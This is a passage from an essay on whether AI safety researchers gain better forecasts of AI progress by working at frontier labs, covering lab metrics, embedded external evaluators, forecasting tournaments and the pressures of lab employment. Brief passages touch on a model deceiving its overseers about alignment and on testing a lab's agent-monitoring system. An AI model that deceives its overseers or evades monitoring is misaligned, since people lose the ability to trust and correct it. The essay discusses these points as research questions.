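One reader replied that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. A team may now have an agent build fifty charts it would never have built by hand, which raises AI's share of the work but may not speed up the research. The reader preferred to ask how much faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve. This comparison is also imperfect, because faster staff without AI would still write less code and do more of other things. Another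 reader suggested that Redwood or a similar group write survey questions for the labs to put to their staff, which would give outsiders better figures without anyone changing jobs.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By August, Anthropic's models scored so near the top of its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer register further improvement. Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone who takes a job at a lab to see its internal measurements may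 find that the lab lacks good ones.

Outsiders can sometimes work out more from published figures than the company stated. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much as Astra (0.592 × 0.85 ÷ 0.172), so Astra had about a quarter of the total in the workloads OpenAI counted. But OpenAI did not disclose absolute amounts or how long its researchers wait for experiments.

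### What a newcomer gets to see

Rogero's warning about seniority is partly a prediction that labs will restrict access further as the stakes rise, because he thinks they are acutely aware of leaks. The information would then be hardest to get when a forecaster most needed it. He adds that some current staff say privately that they would raise the alarm, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do.

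Nair's account suggests that even a well-placed researcher sees only part of a company. He worked on some of OpenAI's most important models, yet he told Latent Space that he knew very little about its robotics team and hadn't been closely involved with the smaller reasoning models. He attributed this to working in a different part of the organisation, which need not imply secrecy. He guessed that 50 to 100 people contributed to the original o1. A safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2023 to learn where AI was heading would have needed to be one of them, or know one willing to talk, to get much of the early warning in the table.

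Rogero also rejects the separate argument for joining a lab to learn machine learning. He accepted it until a colleague pointed out how high the hiring bar was. He also thinks labs are poor places to learn, with chaotic hierarchies, high turnover and little mentoring. These problems would matter less to someone who could already do the work and wanted to see it at full scale, but she would still need colleagues with time to explain what she was seeing.

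Daily contact teaches people how their colleagues think. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote a post that tried to combine how capabilities researchers and alignment researchers see the future. He took the assumption that artificial general intelligence is close and will look much like today's models from the capabilities side. Today's models mostly do what people ask, so the first such system might be safe enough. It would then build and align its successor, which would do the same.

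Gao worries that at some point in this chain a model will be able to build its successor but not align it. People can check that a system is extremely capable by asking it to make a trillion dollars. To check that it is aligned, they have to tell an honest system from one that is deceiving them, which gets harder as systems get smarter. He concluded that researchers should look for ways to make progress on alignment easier to verify, and he became less dismissive of work on aligning current models.

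Contact with capabilities researchers helped Gao take seriously a future he thought unlikely, and it changed his view of which research was worth doing. But he published his argument, which uses no private figures and gives no date, so an outsider could learn as much by reading it for ten minutes. To write such a post, an outsider would have needed long conversations with capabilities researchers, which she could have had without working with them.

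### Learning the same things from outside

METR already gets much of what a forecaster would want. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information about how they used AI internally and about trends in the pace of progress. METR's staff saw figures from four companies, while an employee usually sees only their own company's.

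The public learned less than METR did. Companies could withdraw without anyone being told, and they could remove private details from the report. METR says this removed some interesting supporting details, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. METR depends on good relations with the companies, which affected how hard it pushed back. Someone who wants this understanding for their own forecasts would therefore do better to work at METR than to read its reports. METR has money for such jobs. It said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to track AI systems that improve themselves. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and a proposal for analysing how much automation is speeding up progress inside a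 company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how models perform by release date on several kinds of task, including simplified AI research. The institute's early access to models can be short. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. Such access lets an evaluator learn what a model can do shortly before its release, but little about what produced those abilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly complains that until recently outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

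Epoch AI works mostly from public information, and the labs use its tools. Anthropic's index uses Epoch's automation scale, and OpenAI used Epoch's list of AI research tasks to sort its agents' work. Epoch can decide what would be worth measuring, but it needs a company to do the measuring. Outsiders can also do some work without access to a lab, as Epoch did when it corrected the Chinchilla formula.

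Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. A researcher can train them further and change one thing at a time to see its effect, which is the best way to learn about causes. But few outsiders could afford to repeat a frontier company's largest experiments, and during rapid change, four months could include the turning point a forecaster most wants to catch.

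The law requires some disclosure. Apollo Research (2026) says weak access for evaluators could undermine rules including the European Union's AI Act and code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The European rules require technical documentation that covers the computing power used in training, which companies must give to regulators on request but need not publish. A forecaster may therefore learn more by working for a regulator than by reading what the law makes public.

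Companies' own safety reports arrive late. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the cut-off. If Nair's estimate of the lead is right, insiders could have been using a newer generation of models by then.

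Former staff can explain things that no document covers. Within months of leaving OpenAI, Nair told podcast listeners when reasoning training had started to work and how far ahead the company was. He did not describe the method, and confidentiality agreements limit what others can say.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest substitute for a job at a lab is working inside one as an external evaluator. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and it had started by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require them to remove only narrow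 kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six METR researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If METR thinks a redaction by Anthropic goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

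The forecaster in the first section left an independent evaluation group to see a lab's records. This arrangement removes much of the reason for that move. She could see many of the same records while METR paid her salary, without owning shares in Anthropic, and she could publish more freely than most employees. She is unlikely to get one of the six places, but a job on the lab team that holds the same records may be just as hard to get.

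The arrangement has gaps that matter for prediction. By default the team doesn't see model architecture, because Anthropic worries about leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers can't see the embedded team's work, so METR's wider forecasting can use only what the six publish. Because the agreement is about risk, evaluators can ask whether Claude is speeding up research, but they may have a weaker claim to the records of an abandoned training method.

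OpenAI has promised something similar. METR lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. This was much more limited than a permanent place inside the company. Apollo Research said in September that it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but did not say that it had started.

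### What only employees can learn

Employees still have the most complete view of how a company makes its models. Those on the training teams know the architecture, hear which ideas failed and why, and see results between releases. Nair told Latent Space that progress looks like a series of leaps from outside but felt smooth at OpenAI, where researchers combined many small improvements and each run was slightly better. Someone who sees every run can notice that gains are shrinking, or that a new method is improving unusually fast, before outsiders see the next release.

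Employees can also test their own ideas about causes. If a researcher on a training team suspects that a method will stop improving at ten times the scale, she may be able to get the computing power to find out. An embedded evaluator can read the results of such experiments but would usually have to persuade someone else to run one.

Few safety jobs come with any of this, and people in some of them may learn less about the causes of progress than the METR team does. A safety researcher who wants the knowledge that outsiders can't get would probably have to take a capabilities job or work very closely with capabilities researchers.

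## Whether lab staff predict AI progress more accurately

People on a lab's training teams know things that outsiders don't, but they may still forecast no better. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of world affairs disagreed deeply about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Their disagreement made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

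The heads of AI companies also disagree, as predictions collected by the Forecasting Research Institute show. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Eight months later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI with all human cognitive abilities in perhaps five to ten years. Their predictions conflicted even though both men had access to a frontier lab's unreleased models.

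Tetlock assessed the Cold War analysts by asking for predictions that events could prove wrong, then waiting for the outcomes. No published study seems to have done this with enough lab staff to show whether they forecast AI progress better than outsiders. The evidence comes from surveys that include a few lab staff and from the public predictions of well-known people.

### What a fair comparison needs

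A fair test would put the same questions to lab staff and outsiders on the same day. Each question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, as in "Will a public model solve half the problems on this test by the end of next year?" A forecast such as "AI will soon transform programming" has neither, so it can't be scored. The organisers also have to keep every forecast, because people tend to remember the few that came true.

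Forecasters should give probabilities so that the organisers can check their calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 80% on a hundred questions is well calibrated if about eighty of the events happen. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

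Suppose an outsider and a lab employee forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. The outsider says 50% every time, which gives no idea which events to expect, and his score is 0.5² = 0.25 (lower is better). The employee says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but her score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. If she had been overconfident and said 100% and 0% instead, the same two mistakes would have given her a score of 0.20, removing almost half of her advantage over the outsider.

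Good forecasters often have similar scores. On questions taken from prediction markets, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in past forecasting tournaments) scored about 0.039 and the best AI system 0.059, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) by Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters. If a lab employee and an outsider also differed by 0.02 on average, and the difference between their scores typically varied by 0.2 from one question to the next, it would take about 400 independent questions to be reasonably sure which of them was better.

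With fewer questions, a lead may be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the site's scale. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

Questions about AI are also rarely independent. Suppose forecasters in a survey predict whether models will pass four hard tests, and the results depend mostly on whether one new training method works. An optimist will then tend to be right or wrong about all four together. If the method has an even chance of working, an optimist with no skill will get all four right about half the time, compared with one time in 16 for four independent questions with even odds. Someone who correctly predicted several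 benchmark results in the same year may therefore have made only one good guess.

### Specialists, generalists and trend lines

Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. In Harford's summary, the specialists were no more accurate than random guessing. They did no better in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules that extended past trends were more accurate than both groups. The worst forecasters explained everything with one big theory, and their long-range forecasts about their own specialty were especially poor.

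Tetlock's research on political forecasting is a warning to anyone who joins a lab to build a causal model of AI progress, because a detailed theory can make a forecaster more confident without making her more accurate. However, most of his experts lacked the kind of private data that lab staff have, and few political trends are as regular as the growth in computing power used for AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI directly. It brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Three years later, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. For four of the AI questions, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome,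 as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
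| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, though the experts did so by less. This is the best tournament evidence that knowing about AI helps, although all four results depended partly on the same advances in language models.

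The experts' advantage disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute compared scores across all 38 questions. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters scored nearly the same. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse.

The experts' better scores on AI may owe more to a general optimism about their own subject than to an understanding of what drives it. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon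 dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend again did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions do little to reward foreseeing a turning point, which is where a causal model should help most.

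None of these figures separates lab staff from other AI experts, so the tournament can't show whether working at a lab makes an expert's forecasts more accurate.

### A panel that includes lab staff

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closer to separating them. It has asked its members new questions about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered.

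Only 20 of the experts, about 6%, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Staff of the leading labs made up 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited but only 8% of those who responded. The researchers gave the lab staff's answers extra weight, raising their share to 16%. This would correct for lab staff being busier, but it would not help if those who knew most stayed away because they couldn't use what they knew.

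Computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists made much the same predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the popular view that AI company employees are unusually optimistic may be wrong.

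That result is hard to apply to frontier labs, because 56 of the 76 people in the industry group worked elsewhere. The comparison also covers only what people predicted, not how accurate they were. Still, if lab staff understand AI progress much better than everyone else, it is surprising that a group in which they made up about a quarter gave such ordinary predictions.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found something similar in a smaller survey, where differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. They contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff and 25 AI policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of their results combine the industry and policy groups into one group of AI experts. That group disagreed most about whether progress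 would be slow up to 2030, with the middle half giving probabilities from 16.5% to 60%.

LEAP's experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

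One reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the whole jump came from a few problems. An OpenAI employee who had seen the model's results early could have beaten the panel on this question, but she might have learned very little from them about AI in 2030.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons are a better test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median prediction of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours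 and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, already only slightly below the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

People who had tested the model in March could have forecast much better than the panel, and anyone outside the labs could also have done better by using METR's published trend. At METR's slowest rate, a doubling every 196 days, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.7 hours by the end of December, which is more than the median expert's figure. METR's fastest rate gives almost 11 hours. (METR calculated both rates from tasks that models complete half the time, and the 80% figure may grow differently.) The panel's mistake was mostly to expect progress to slow down.

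The same survey asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, while extrapolating from METR's slowest rate of progress gives 2027. If the experts have underestimated progress again, that will be stronger evidence for relying on trend lines than for relying on inside knowledge.

### Forecasts by outsiders and former staff

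Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of the future, in August 2021, when he worked at a small research group and before he joined OpenAI. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model by 2023, and then to focus more on refining their models than on making them much larger. He also expected chatbots to become popular and AI assistants to mature by 2026. All of this was close to what happened, and he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

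He was wrong about other things. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival political territories, which fits events less well.

Kokotajlo drew on published research about scaling, so his scenario is good evidence that an outsider can predict AI progress several years ahead. It's weaker evidence that outsiders generally can, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers went back to his scenario because so much of it came true. He also didn't attach probabilities to most of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

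*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, a year after Kokotajlo left OpenAI. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes a future in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and it includes predictions that readers could check within months. One was that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by mid-2025. The best published scores that August were around 75%.

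In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of their descriptions of events were on track. At that pace, something they had placed two years ahead would take about three. To their credit, they published a figure that made their forecast look too fast. The grade is slightly unfair, because the scenario was faster than most of the authors expected. Kokotajlo's median date when it came out was 2028.

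Kokotajlo's best-known forecast from before he worked at a lab was roughly right or a little slow, and his best-known forecast from afterwards was too fast in its first year. His record doesn't show whether working at OpenAI made him a better or worse forecaster, because the later forecast made more precise claims about events that are harder to predict.

Outsiders without his reputation have also had mixed results. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded the ten predictions it had made a year earlier. Two were right, five partly right and three wrong. Because half were only partly right, the overall result depends a lot on how generous the grader is. This is a common problem with predictions made without a rule for judging them.

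### Forecasts by people inside the labs

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. The prediction was wrong if it covered programmers everywhere. In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. But *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%, eight months after the latest date he had given for 90%. The two claims may count code differently, and both come from Anthropic.

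But anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast as hype would have been more wrong. Claude's share of code at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was right that it would soon become very large, but he expected this too early, at least if he meant code in general.

His bigger predictions will get their first real test over the next few years. In January 2025 he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. Two months later Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2027. The median LEAP expert, by contrast, expects general AI in 2050, provided that it arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition for that question, under which the AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical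 occupation at no more than five times the cost. The definitions differ, but wording alone can't explain a gap of more than twenty years.

Another LEAP figure that people compare with the labs' predictions is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but its question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. After critics explained the difference, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

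In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might completely fail. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the intern. This is the clearest case of a lab setting a goal almost a year ahead and then reporting that it had met it. However, OpenAI also decided what counted as an intern and whether its system qualified. A stricter judge might have hesitated, because the system still often needed human help with longer tasks.

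Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He was too optimistic even though he could see everything Meta had built and much of what it planned. His surprise may have had more to do with Meta than with AI in general, since Meta's models had not been among the strongest. An employee of any one lab sees that company's progress every day and may likewise mistake it for the whole field's.

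### What distorts the comparison

People who expect fast progress have more reason to join a lab. Suppose 50 researchers expect fast progress and 50 expect slow progress, and labs hire 20 from the first group and 5 from the second. If progress turns out to be fast, 80% of the lab staff will have been right, compared with 40% of the researchers who stayed outside. The staff will look like much better forecasters even though the job has taught them nothing. If progress turns out to be slow, they will look much worse.

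A study could avoid this problem by comparing people's forecasts before and after they join a lab, or by comparing the forecasts of people who took a lab job with those of people who turned one down. Neither kind of study seems to exist. Pressure on employees' beliefs could also change their forecasts after they join, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

Companies can also make some of their own forecasts come true. OpenAI could move researchers and chips to the intern project if it fell behind, and Anthropic can raise Claude's share of its code by telling its engineers to use Claude more. Harford says people often make forecasts to shape the future as well as describe it. An employee who predicts that her company will meet such a target may be right because she knows how determined the company is. That knowledge is useful, but it is about a plan, which becomes public when the company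 announces the target. It helps her little in predicting what the company will be unable to do, however hard it tries.

Lab leaders also make public statements for reasons other than forecasting. A company that needs money benefits if investors believe its products will soon do most human work, and a company that wants regulation may stress how close the danger is. The same executive might give a later date in a private bet. Their speeches are therefore a poor guide to what lab staff believe, and if Amodei's or Musk's dates turn out to be wrong, that won't prove that their researchers are bad forecasters. Zuckerberg's admission is more credible than most such statements because it didn't make Meta look successful.

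The most important gap in the evidence is that insiders seldom publish their best forecasts, because these rely on confidential results. This makes insiders look worse at forecasting than they are. An OpenAI employee could easily have won the FrontierMath bets at The Curve in 2024, but only by hinting at a secret. Most lab staff who answer surveys such as LEAP may have no such secrets, or may leave them out of their answers.

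Without revealing anything early, labs could test whether their staff predict AI progress more accurately than outsiders. A company could ask its researchers for probabilities on a few hundred questions about the field, keep the answers private, and let an independent group publish them a year or two later next to forecasts that outsiders made on the same dates. It could include questions about competitors' models, so that staff couldn't score well just by knowing their own company's plans. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic would be well placed to run this exercise.

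### Months ahead and years ahead

Over a few months, lab staff can almost certainly make better predictions than most outsiders about a model that already exists inside their company. In the 2026 time horizon forecasts, for example, some people had already known for weeks about a result that the panel expected near the end of the year. But this advantage comes from knowing a secret, so it gives little support to the second premise of the prediction argument, which is about causal understanding.

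Good forecasting practice may give a longer lead than working in a lab does. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a gain of eight months, while lab staff now seem to be one to three months ahead of the public on finished models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the study concerned world affairs and superforecasters have done badly on AI. Still, a safety researcher who wants to forecast better should probably learn to use base rates and trend lines before she changes employers.

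There is no scored, multi-year record of lab staff's forecasts to compare with outsiders' forecasts. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy about the near future and their views of the long-term risks. A good record over months is therefore little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2040, whether they work in a lab or not.

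Insiders' long-range views can also change quickly. In January 2025, Hassabis said general AI was probably three to five years away, and by August he said five to ten, possibly at the lower end. A forecast that changes by years within a few months can't have rested on a very firm understanding of the causes.

Outsiders' causal models have failed over long periods too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built one of the most detailed models of when AI might transform the world. It combined estimates of the computation needed, the price of computing power, spending and the pace of algorithmic progress, and gave about an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040. Her figure for algorithmic progress was far too low. She had rounded it down from the only study then available, by Danny Hernandez and a colleague at OpenAI.

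This example partly supports the prediction argument, because someone at a lab in 2020 might have noticed that algorithms for language models were improving faster than the published study suggested. But the lab's own researchers had produced the low figure, using image-recognition systems, and they gave no sign of knowing that it would mislead people about language models. For forecasts years ahead, the second premise therefore depends on the argument that causal models help at turning points, and there is no record yet of lab staff forecasting turning points better than outsiders.

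## How working at a lab can change a researcher's judgement

A researcher who joins a lab to improve her forecasts also gains a salary, shares in the company and new colleagues, all of which may change how she interprets what she learns. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by someone about to join a lab's safety team, argues that working at a lab can improve a researcher's predictions. It also gives a reason to distrust that argument, warning that the job will probably change a person's views in ways she wouldn't endorse today, perhaps too slowly for her to notice.

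In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), the campaigner Holly Elmore says that people who joined a lab because they think it cares about saving the world, or because they hope to influence it, are deluded and should quit. Nobody has shown that lab work corrupts everyone, but it could still distort people's judgement to some degree through money, colleagues' opinions, the departure of those who worry most, or research priorities that follow the company's needs.

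### Money

Google DeepMind and Meta staff can sell their shares on the stock market, but Anthropic and OpenAI staff have rarely had the chance to sell theirs. Employees also receive shares gradually, so they lose money by leaving early. Suppose a researcher would give up $2 million by resigning this year. She may feel she has to resign if she concludes that her company is making a catastrophe more likely. Concluding that AI will improve quickly would cost her nothing, because fast progress would probably make her shares more valuable.

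Money is therefore likely to distort her view of the danger, and of her employer's conduct, more than her forecast of next year's benchmark scores. If it affected the forecast, it would probably make it too optimistic, but the Forecasting Research Institute found little sign of unusual optimism among the industry experts it surveyed. She will also learn within months if a benchmark forecast was wrong, whereas she may hold a mistaken view of the danger for years.

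People's interests can bias their predictions even when they try to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn a small bonus by correctly predicting how much a judge would award. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants'. When people read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap fell to about $6,900. A researcher considering a lab job might protect her judgement by assessing the evidence before she accepts the lab's shares. But the participants played their roles only briefly and for small sums, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be over years at a lab.

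A financial interest can also outlast the job, because former employees with unsold shares still gain if the company does well. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars, unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice in May 2024.

### Colleagues

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* says that a new employee's views will tend to move towards the median view of the people around her, unless she is very sure of her views and very good at defending them. The median lab employee may be less afraid of future AI systems than she is. A former OpenAI employee who replied to Elmore on a forum said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone. The former employee had struggled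 with this while at OpenAI, and thought that money, status and peer pressure strongly affect even people who believe they are immune.

Some defenders of lab work reply that a worried newcomer also influences her colleagues. Suppose she thinks catastrophe is 60% likely and joins 19 people who think it is 10% likely. The team's average estimate is then 12.5%. If everyone moves halfway towards that average, she drops to about 36% and each of the others rises to about 11%. The average stays the same, but her estimate has changed far more than anyone else's.

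Colleagues can also agree on a wrong theory of what drives progress. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind until about 2020, told Manifold host Hsu that perhaps the most notable thing was how little work the company was doing on language. Its leaders believed that an intelligent system needed to learn from acting in an environment, so DeepMind mostly trained agents in simulated worlds. A safety researcher who joined to learn where AI was going would have worked with excellent people at a company focused on the wrong method for the next few years. This example bears directly on the prediction argument because the mistake was about progress, and nobody needed a financial motive to make it.

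Rogero cites Ngo as someone who saw first-hand how pressure inside a lab distorts thinking. Ngo describes his experience more mildly in his interview with Hsu. He says that as OpenAI's in-house futurist he had a lot of intellectual freedom and escaped many of the usual pressures to do certain kinds of research. He now works independently and tries to insulate his thinking from research institutions, which he thinks constrain people even in subtle ways. He gives the example of tenured professors, who could study anything but mostly stay with their earlier subjects. He doesn't claim that OpenAI distorted his forecasts, but he thinks many people's beliefs about AI depend partly on how those beliefs reflect on them, and he has tried to think less in this way. He also suspects that his closeness to the labs makes him see them as more transparent than they are.

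Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he left partly because it's hard to be impartial about a company while working closely with its people every day.

### Who leaves

The average opinion at a lab can change when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two members of a ten-person safety team think catastrophe is 80% likely and the other eight think it is 10% likely. The average is 24%. If the two most worried people resign, it falls to 10%. The next person to join will find that everyone agrees, and may assume they all reached the same conclusion from good evidence.

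OpenAI lost many of the staff who were most worried about AI safety. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of those who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the subject were being "increasingly marginalized". He had already resigned and had his own reasons to think badly of the company, but the departures were public.

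Conformity may have contributed. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign after it fired Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, later said there had been pressure to sign. Zvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that a large share of those who hadn't signed were gone within about six months. His most charitable explanation is that they disagreed with the company's direction and either felt unwelcome or thought their work was harmful.

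A researcher who leaves a lab may complain that people there fail to act on their values, not that the job distorted their beliefs. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote in his resignation letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the ‘world is in peril’*. He had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society more broadly. People can give in to such pressures even when they judge the danger correctly. Sharma also left believing that the world is in peril, so working at Anthropic hadn't made him complacent.

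Ngo's resignation message of November 2024 is also about trust. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder for him to believe his work at OpenAI would benefit the world. Neither man said his colleagues had misjudged the pace of AI progress. Still, when people with such doubts leave, those who remain hear fewer objections.

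### Research the company can use

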